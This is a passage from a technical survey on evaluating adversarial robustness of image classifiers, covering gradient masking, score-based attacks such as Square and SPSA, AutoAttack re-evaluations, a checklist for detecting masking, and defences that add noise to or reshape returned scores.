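The comparison has to be image by image, because totals can hide evidence of masking. If the score-based attack fools only 400 images, robust accuracy under that attack is 55% and the totals show no reversal, but the 40 extra images are just as informative as before.

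If the score-based attack fools none of the 500 images, the model may still have masked gradients, because the attack may simply be too weak. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack ordinarily leaves about 6 to 10 points more accuracy than AutoAttack, and the gap is usually wider on ImageNet. Some obstacles also stop both score-based and white-box attacks. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 defence called Adversarial Interpolation at ε = 8/255. PGD left 73.5% accuracy and the score-based attack SPSA left 73.0%, so the two results seemed to confirm each other, but AutoAttack left only 39.0%.

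### A saturated loss

Rounding alone can make an attack on a very confident model fail. If the correct class has a logit of 30, one wrong class has a logit of 0, and the rest are far lower, the wrong class has a probability of e⁻³⁰, or about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The correct class has a probability of 1 minus that amount, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. The computer therefore rounds the probability to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy loss, −log 1, is exactly 0.

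An attacker now tries a small change that narrows the gap between the logits from 30 to 29.9. The probability of the wrong class rises to about 1.0 × 10⁻¹³, but the loss is 0 before and after, so the finite difference is 0. It stays 0 for every other small change until the gap falls to about 17. The margin loss, by contrast, falls from 30 to 29.9, a change that 32-bit numbers can easily represent because they are only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart near 30.

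An evaluator with the weights can read the logits directly, but an outsider can recover the logit margin from probabilities only if the service reports them with enough precision. If the service rounds to four decimals, it returns 1.0000 and 0.0000 whenever the margin is above about 10.

The gradient from a backward pass stays nonzero at somewhat larger logit gaps than the loss does. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each wrong logit equals that class's probability, which at a gap of 30 is about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a 32-bit number can represent that. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it may still work at this gap, where a score-based attack on the same loss cannot start. At a gap of a little over 100, the probability rounds to zero and PGD gets no gradient either.

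In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, so PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which does not change the model's decisions, PGD estimated the defence's robustness much more accurately.

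### Why random search can succeed where gradient estimates fail

Estimating a gradient from scores can fail for the same reason PGD did. A very short trial step measures nearly the same local slope that a backward pass computes, so if that slope is misleading, the estimate is too.

A defence might round every value of a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest multiple of 1/8. If the values are spread evenly, a trial step of 0.001 pushes about 25 of the 3,072 values across a rounding threshold. The changes to the other values are rounded away and don't affect the score. Dividing the resulting jump in the score by such a small step gives a large slope that depends mostly on which values happened to be near a threshold. A step of 8/255, the full budget, pushes about 770 values across.

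Square Attack always works at this larger scale because every change it tests sets perturbation values to +ε or −ε, so a peak in the loss close to the image does not affect it. In an invented example, suppose the loss climbs to 3 in the direction of the gradient and drops back to 1 at the edge of the budget, while in another direction it rises steadily to 4. PGD's first step follows the gradient, but random search compares the losses at the edge, 1 and 4, and picks the second direction.

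Attacks that estimate gradients can get part of this advantage by using a larger trial step. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes analytic gradients, which describe an infinitesimally small region, from methods that measure the effect of finite changes.

In Gomes's tests, SPSA used 256 samples for each of 15 steps and left accuracy within half a point of PGD's on two defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Croce and Hein attacked what appear to be the same two defences using Square with 5,000 queries. Square left accuracy 4.5 and 5.3 points lower than their cross-entropy version of PGD did, which is enough to raise suspicion of gradient masking. The test images and white-box attacks differed between the two studies, so this comparison of SPSA and Square is only suggestive.

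Andriushchenko and colleagues state that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack because it uses no local gradient information. They are right that the attack does not need gradients, but it still needs scores that change when the input changes and stay the same when the same input is queried again.

### The first cases

Two papers from early 2018 showed how common gradient masking was. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack measures. The extra risk that a stronger attack measures is a lower bound on this difference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference and concluded that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

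| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack that lowered it | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA | Uesato and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA | Uesato and colleagues |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole model | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | Uesato and colleagues |
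| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | PGD with a substitute backward pass | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | PGD with a substitute backward pass | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | PGD with a substitute backward pass | Athalye and colleagues |

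Only the first two rows show a score-based attack succeeding. The denoiser was fully differentiable, and its designers had tested it only with examples transferred from the undefended network, so ordinary PGD was enough to break it. Most of the "before" numbers in Uesato and colleagues' rows come from transferred examples, because the designers of JPEG compression and PixelDefend either could not run a direct gradient attack or had ruled one out.

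The analyses in the two PixelDefend rows support each other, because they started from different published numbers and used different attacks but ended at 10% and 9%. Uesato and colleagues note that their attack took a lot of computation, since every query runs the purification procedure, and that a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

As a control, Uesato and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. PGD reduced accuracy to 47% and SPSA to 51%, and only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA. They describe this as far from conclusive, but it is what one would expect if the model's gradients are not masked.

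Thermometer encoding shows how much a reversed gap can understate the damage. The defence replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros marking which thresholds it exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. In the original evaluation of the adversarially trained version, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model left 67%, a 13-point reversal. The repaired white-box attack then left 30%.

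### AutoAttack's re-evaluations

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the reported figure for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five CIFAR-10 defences, named after the papers' authors, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The two APGD columns show results for AutoAttack's version of PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with AutoAttack's margin loss.

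| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 61.30 | 34.22 |

On the first three, Square beat the cross-entropy attack, and changing the white-box attack's loss fixed most of its failure. Accuracy under Square was a poor estimate of robustness on two of them. The Pang model, for example, kept 35.82% accuracy under Square and none under the better gradient attack. Xiao's defence is the strongest case for running a score-based attack, because both versions of APGD left accuracy at least 11.9 points higher than Square did, and FAB, AutoAttack's third gradient-based component, fooled none of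 the images the model had classified correctly.

Comparing Square with the cross-entropy attack doesn't reveal the problem in Kim and Wang's defence. The cross-entropy attack gave a robust accuracy 22 points too high, but Square was even weaker, as it would be on a model without gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's results also allow a rough test of the check. They attacked 28 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. On nine, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy over 10 points higher than AutoAttack did. Square left lower accuracy than the cross-entropy attack on seven of these nine models and on none of the other 19. Comparing only overall accuracy therefore caught most of the serious failures in this sample without a false alarm. The sample is small, though, and AutoAttack may itself overestimate the robustness of some models.

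On MNIST, Square reduced accuracy more than every gradient attack did on eight of the nine models, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of those eight has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88% and AutoAttack to 93.96%, so the gradient attack overestimated its robust accuracy by between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Square can therefore slightly outperform gradient attacks even on a model with a strong defence.

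Square fails most clearly on randomized defences. One ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy kept 78.61% under Square but only 48.81% under the cross-entropy attack with averaged gradients. Square was adapted to randomness by accepting a change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 forward passes.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Gradient masking still affects recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for voting, found that PGD, APGD and PGD with momentum all suffered from masking on a ResNet-20 when they used the cross-entropy loss. The momentum attack left one model with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255, where accuracy should be zero because the attacker can replace the entire image. Exposing the problem did not require a score-based attack, and the remedy was again to change the loss.

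Some papers still wrongly infer that a defence does not mask gradients because black-box attacks do no better than gradient attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square with at most 5,000 queries and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only labels. The paper calls these rates comparable to or lower than those of gradient attacks, and takes this as a sign of genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. The results are consistent with genuine robustness, but also with a defence that hinders gradient, score-based and label-only attacks alike. Bit-depth reduction is a form of rounding, and Athalye and colleagues bypassed it in 2018 by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

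*INSIGHT* (2025) similarly concludes that its system for explaining flaws in AI-generated images does not rely on gradient masking, because the system remained more stable than its competitors under Square and a label-only attack. To support that conclusion, a white-box attack would have to succeed at least as often as those two attacks.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) has a design better suited to detecting gradient masking. According to its title, the training method interferes with gradient attacks, so masking is the obvious concern. The evaluation uses PGD, both versions of APGD, transferred examples and a separate Square attack. Together, these attacks can expose masking if their results are compared on individual images as well as in total.

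### Running the check

A useful check goes through the following steps in order.

1. Run the best available white-box attack, then run the score-based attack on the images that survived. Any success lowers the reported robust accuracy. If none of 300 surviving images falls, the share that this particular attack could fool is probably below 1%.
2. Use the margin loss, computed from logits. With cross-entropy, a confident model can make every query look the same.
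3. Set a query cap and test for convergence. Run the attack separately at, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, because Square adapts its schedule to the cap. If the success rate is still rising at the largest cap, a failure to beat PGD means little. This is the usual situation on ImageNet.
4. Repeat both attacks over a range of ε. Success should increase with ε. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so on a balanced ten-class test set no deterministic model can keep more than 10% accuracy. At ε = 1, the accuracy should be zero.
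5. If the model is randomized, average each score over repeated queries. With 20 repetitions, the noise falls by a factor of about 4.5 and the number of queries rises by a factor of 20. Test the final examples repeatedly as well. In their strictest tests, Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model erred ten times out of ten.
6. If the score-based attack finds anything, repair the white-box attack and run it again on all the images.

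*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used SPSA to check for gradient masking and found no sign of it. SPSA evaluated 8,192 samples in each of 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries per image, and left 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for PGD. The paper also plotted the final margin that each attack reached on each image. Most points lay near the diagonal, and SPSA did better on relatively few images. Unlike comparing successes, comparing margins can show that PGD is stuck even on images that neither attack fools.

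The repair depends on what ruined the gradient. For a saturated loss, the evaluator switches to the margin loss. For a non-differentiable step, Athalye and colleagues keep the step in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. With thermometer encoding, for example, the hard threshold becomes a ramp. If the defence changes the image only slightly while cleaning it, the backward pass can treat the cleaned image as the original. For a randomized model, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over several random draws at each step, and ten draws were enough for one defence that switches off units at random. For a long purification loop, they suggest searching over a different set of variables that the loop leaves unchanged.

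AutoAttack automates the first step by running Square last. According to Ecosyste.ms' *auto-attack*, a copy of the software's public notes, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. One check issues a warning if Square further lowers the robust accuracy after the gradient attacks have run. The reported accuracy may then still be too high, and the user should try more queries or an attack designed for the model.

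### False alarms, misses and other diagnostics

A score-based attack can beat a white-box attack even when the defence is sound. Gomes trained a network on PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, the standard way to get sound gradients. At ε = 8/255, PGD left 38.0% accuracy, SPSA 36.0% and AutoAttack 33.0%. PGD overestimated the network's robustness, but perhaps only because 25 steps were too few. Mistakes in the test setup can also make the score-based attack look stronger, for instance if one attack measures ε on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on rescaled values. Checking the distance of each adversarial example on the original pixel scale rules this out.

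Misses are more dangerous because they leave an overestimate of robustness uncorrected. Gomes also tested a network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates. PGD left 11.5% accuracy and SPSA, the score-based attack, left 41.0%, which is the usual order for a model without gradient masking. But AutoAttack left 0.0%, so the PGD result was too high, and comparing it with SPSA did not reveal the error.

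Diagnostics that take less compute can fill some of the gaps. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and rerunning PGD detects a saturated loss, since a sound attack should give nearly the same accuracy each time. Comparing FGSM with a strong attack detects learned masking. Adversarial Interpolation kept 76.0% accuracy under FGSM and 39.0% under AutoAttack, a far larger gap than on the defences without masking, and an unlimited PGD attack still left 4.0%. Gomes objects that such signs are mostly yes-or-no, and that black-box tests are slow and sensitive to their settings. He proposes continuous measures, such as the average length of the gradient, or the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the perturbation that PGD finds. These measures can suggest a problem, but only a successful attack proves that the accuracy is too high.

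Diagnostics and fixed sets of attacks cannot replace an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a common pattern in which researchers tested defences only against static, relatively weak attacks, and stronger attacks promptly broke them. A defence could pass AutoAttack without being robust. For example, random changes to the input can stop Square and FAB, and a rounding step can stop PGD. An evaluator who knows about both can average over the randomness and skip the rounding in the backward pass.

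*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found a version of this problem in fully differentiable models. Adding a small convolutional network in front of a classifier strongly masked the gradients, even though the network contained no rounding or other obvious cause. Square and a version of PGD with estimated gradients could expose the masking, but not once the models were combined into a randomized ensemble. AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomized models, recommended in a warning that is easy to miss. That mode contains only gradient attacks, so it omits Square, the one component that could have detected the masking.

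A defence can also be designed to interfere with this check. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a deterministic method that lowers the success of score-based attacks without reducing clean accuracy, but increases inference time by about 15%. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help against such a defence, because the same input always gets the same scores. An evaluator who has the weights can remove the added component and attack the undefended model. If the component never changes the predicted class, every adversarial example for the undefended model also fools the defended one.

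## Noisy and altered scores that raise the query count

The owner of a deployed model can make each score query less informative without making the classifier harder to fool, by adding random noise to the input or the scores, or by rounding, rescaling or reshaping the scores before returning them. These defences change few or no labels and have no guarantee comparable to the proved bound for Głuch and Urbanke's random partition of the input space, which does change the labels. They affect score-based attacks roughly as gradient masking affects PGD.

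### What it costs to average out noise

Suppose every answer equals the true margin plus fresh noise with standard deviation σ. As before, the attacker compares f(x + μu) with f(x) for a random direction u and a smoothing width μ. The true difference typically has size μ‖g‖. The two answers also carry independent noise, and their difference has a noise term with standard deviation √2σ. Dividing by μ gives a slope whose error has standard deviation

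√2σ/μ.

Averaging M answers at each point divides this error by √M. Bringing it down to ‖g‖, the size of a typical slope, therefore takes

M = 2(σ/(μ‖g‖))²

repetitions. Halving the width or doubling the noise multiplies the cost by four.

Attackers who estimate gradients can also use the extra queries to try new random directions. With the noise added to the earlier formula for the estimate's length, the number of directions needed for a given cosine similarity grows by a factor of 1 + 2(σ/(μ‖g‖))². Repeating each query M times instead multiplies the number of queries by M + 2(σ/(μ‖g‖))², so repetition never reaches the same similarity with fewer queries.

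In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images, and the margin between probabilities varied with an average standard deviation of 0.04. If the margin is nearly linear over such short distances, its gradient has a length of about 4.

| Width μ | Typical change in the margin | Noise in the difference | Factor on the number of directions | Directions for a cosine of 0.5 |
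|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any small μ, no noise | μ‖g‖ | 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 3 | 3,072 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 201 | 205,824 |

Noise on the input changes the scores in proportion to the gradient's length, and so does the attacker's trial step. The gradient's length therefore cancels, and σ/(μ‖g‖) equals ν/μ, where ν is the standard deviation of the input noise. An attacker whose trial steps are as large as the defender's noise needs only three times as many queries as without the noise. Longer steps reduce the effect of the noise further, but curvature then distorts the measured slope.

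Noise affects random search differently because the attacker uses only the sign of each difference. With the same numbers, a trial that truly lowers the margin by 0.04 appears to raise it 24% of the time, and one that lowers it by 0.004 appears to raise it 47% of the time.

Rounding adds a small error that repeating a query can't remove, because the same input always gets the same answer. Rounding probabilities to two decimals gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.003, far below the 0.04 in the example. Rounding mainly hides small changes in the scores of confidently classified images. In a two-class model, this starts when the gap between the logits reaches about 5.3 with two decimals, compared with about 10 with four decimals. These figures are calculations, and the evaluations of defences described below do not include rounding.

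### Small random noise on the input

Byun and colleagues added noise to every query and attacked a ResNet-50 on 250 ImageNet images with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a cap of 20,000 queries. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the success rate of SimBA from 74.4% to 10.0%, of SimBA-DCT from 95.2% to 10.4%, and of the bandit attack from 98.4% to 16.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%. Byun and colleagues did not adjust these attacks for the noise.

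Attackers can adapt by averaging scores over repeated queries, but Byun and colleagues argue that this would not recover the true score of a nonlinear model. Their first example is xᵀx, whose average over noise at x = 0 is dσ² instead of 0, where σ is now the input noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.01, the difference is about 15. But the noise raises the average by the same amount at every input, so the error cancels when an attacker subtracts two values. Their second example, a ReLU unit, supports the argument better because its error depends on how close the input is to the kink.

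*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tested the ratio ν/μ directly. On CIFAR-10 with ν = μ = 0.01, the gradient-estimating attack NES almost never failed, as the threefold increase in queries in the example would suggest. On ImageNet, lengthening the step μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

They also derived an upper bound on the number of queries that such an attack needs. The bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², so for large ratios it grows quadratically, as above. *Dashed Line Defense* argues that a defender needs a lower bound instead, because a larger upper bound does not prove that the attack becomes slower.

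The next table gives success rates on ImageNet against a ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned the width μ and the number of repeated queries for each attack. "Fine-tuned" means they first trained the model further on noisy images so that it could tolerate more noise.

| Model | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
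| Undefended | 74.90% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Noise 0.02 | 73.00% | 75.5% | 46.4% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuned, noise 0.05 | 71.15% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 65.2% | 85.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.60% | 27.6% | 58.4% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Adversarially trained, noise 0.05 | 58.15% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 36.8% | 61.4% |

Noise hindered Square the least, probably because its steps are large. Moving a value from −ε to +ε changes it by 0.1, five times the noise in the second row, and Square does this to a whole block of pixels at once.

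In a separate ImageNet test capped at 10,000 queries, requesting each score ten times instead of once reduced Square's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, while NES's rose slightly from 76.2% to 78.1%. The NES result fits the calculation for gradient estimates, in which querying a new direction helps at least as much as repeating an old one. On CIFAR-10, repetition reduced NES's failure rate a little, from 48.4% to 44.3%.

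### Random Logit Scaling

Input noise sometimes changes the predicted class, which lowers accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids this by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change. The scaling raises the ratio between the probabilities of any two classes to the power m. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the top probability is 88% for m = 1, 73% for m = 0.5 and practically 100% for m = 10.

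They draw m uniformly from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, m exceeds 10 on about 99% of queries, so most answers contain little more information than the predicted label.

The tests used 1,000 images per dataset and a cap of 10,000 queries, with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and sparse perturbations. The table shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The ZO-signSGD attack steps along the signs of an estimated gradient.

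| Attack | Undefended | Input noise 0.02 | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Change in clean accuracy | 0 | −2.1 points | 0 | 0 |

When Square succeeded against the wider scaling range, it took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended model. The attack therefore either succeeds almost immediately or fails. Its starting stripes and first squares fool the model on many images without any useful feedback, so changing the scores cannot prevent these successes.

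The size of the effect is uncertain. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the wider range, Square's success rate was 43.1% in a test on 1,000 images and 53.0% in another on all 10,000. Sampling error alone can't explain the difference.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested attackers who average repeated answers. On the same ResNet-18, with Square limited to 1,000 steps, averaging ten answers per step raised the success rate from 36.3% to 42.5% against scaling and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01. Averaging 25 to 100 answers raised success against scaling to 70–76%. They acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the effect of the randomness, though this takes many more queries and increases the risk of detection. They tried no other adaptive strategy against their own defence, so its resistance to others is unknown.

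The defence also makes the reported confidence less reliable. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

### Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* reshapes the margin with a fixed rule, so the same input always gets the same answer. The rule divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6. Within each interval it cuts the margins into thin slices and alternates between two formulas. Under one, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls. Under the other, it rises. In the lowest interval, with the settings used in the experiments, a true margin m becomes

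1.8 + 0.7m in one set of slices, and 1.8 − 0.3m in the other.

Suppose the true margin is 4.0 and the defence reports it as 0.60. If an attacker lowers the true margin to 3.9, the defence reports 4.53, and at 3.8 it reports 0.66. Both steps make real progress, but the reported margin rises, so an attack that keeps only improvements stops there. The distortion also affects users. With two classes, a user would see 65% confidence, the value for a margin of 0.60, instead of the 98% that a margin of 4.0 implies.

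The paper proves that the attack is very unlikely to succeed, even with unlimited queries, if each step changes the true margin only slightly. The proof covers a version that picks between the two formulas at random. If each step changes the margin by less than 0.5 and both formulas are equally likely, the success probability is at most 0.5¹¹, or 0.05%. If steps can change the margin by up to 2, the bound is 25%. The proof assumes a starting margin of at least 6 and an attacker who keeps only apparent improvements, as is usual.

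The experiments used only Square and three modified versions of it that account for such defences. They ran on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 2,500 queries. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks. "Modified" refers to the version that worked best against Dashed Line Defense.

| Model | Undefended, ordinary Square | Defended, ordinary Square | Defended, modified Square | Undefended, modified Square | Input noise 0.02, best of the four attacks |
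|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% | 53.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |

The defence keeps the label of every image, while noise alone caused 2.5% to 4.3% of them to be misclassified. Results were similar in a second test with an ℓ2 budget of 10 and a cap of 1,500 queries, where accuracy under the strongest attack was 70.6% to 81.5%.

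The modified attack left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under ordinary Square. Because the attack is weak even without a defence, the 60.9% figure may reflect the attack more than the defence. The paper calls the outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing strategy, but that holds only among the few attacks and defences it compared.

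Such results can depend heavily on the attacks tried. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, an earlier defence from 2022, also reshapes the margin with a fixed rule. On RegNet-Y, one version kept 79.9% accuracy under the standard Square attack but 17.5% under an adapted one. Dashtbani and colleagues independently adapted Square to another version of the defence and raised the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model from 45.8% to 81.4%.

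Researchers disagree about whether randomness helps. Dashtbani and colleagues cite the failure of that defence as a reason to randomize answers, since an attacker can learn a fixed rule. *Dashed Line Defense* rejects random answers because repeated queries can expose them, and estimates that an informed attacker would need only about five times as many queries against a randomized version of its own defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which shares an author with *Random Logit Scaling*, also favours a fixed rule. For each query, the rule chooses slightly altered probabilities that keep the same top class but whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The paper's theorem, like that of Qin and colleagues, gives only an upper limit on how large the gradient can still be, on average, after a given number of steps. An attacker may do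 better than that limit, so the theorem does not prove that the attack must slow down.

### What the wider gap protects against

Neither *Random Logit Scaling* nor *Dashed Line Defense* reports white-box robustness. But neither defence changes any label, so, as with gradient confusion, every adversarial example for the original classifier also fools the defended one. On the ResNet-50, scaling raised accuracy under Square from 0% to 51.5%, measured on correctly classified images. Accuracy under a strong white-box attack would stay near zero, so the gap between the two kinds of attack would widen by about 50 points.

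Score-based results alone can therefore rank defences misleadingly. In tests by Qin and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood the Square attack on 15.9% of images at the same budget of 0.05. The networks and attack settings differ, but scaling an ordinary model's logits appears to protect three times as many images. The order reverses under white-box attacks. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept about 35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while an ordinary network keeps almost none.

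Altered scores also do little against attackers who don't depend on them. Both 2026 defences leave the labels used by label-only attacks unchanged, though these attacks usually need many more queries than score-based ones. An attacker with a good substitute model can compute gradients on it and use the target mainly to check the result. Byun and colleagues tested this with Subspace Attack, using a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 as reference models, and found that small input noise alone was not an effective defence. When they added the noise to an adversarially trained model, the attack's success rate at 20,000 queries fell from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images that the model misclassified before any attack.
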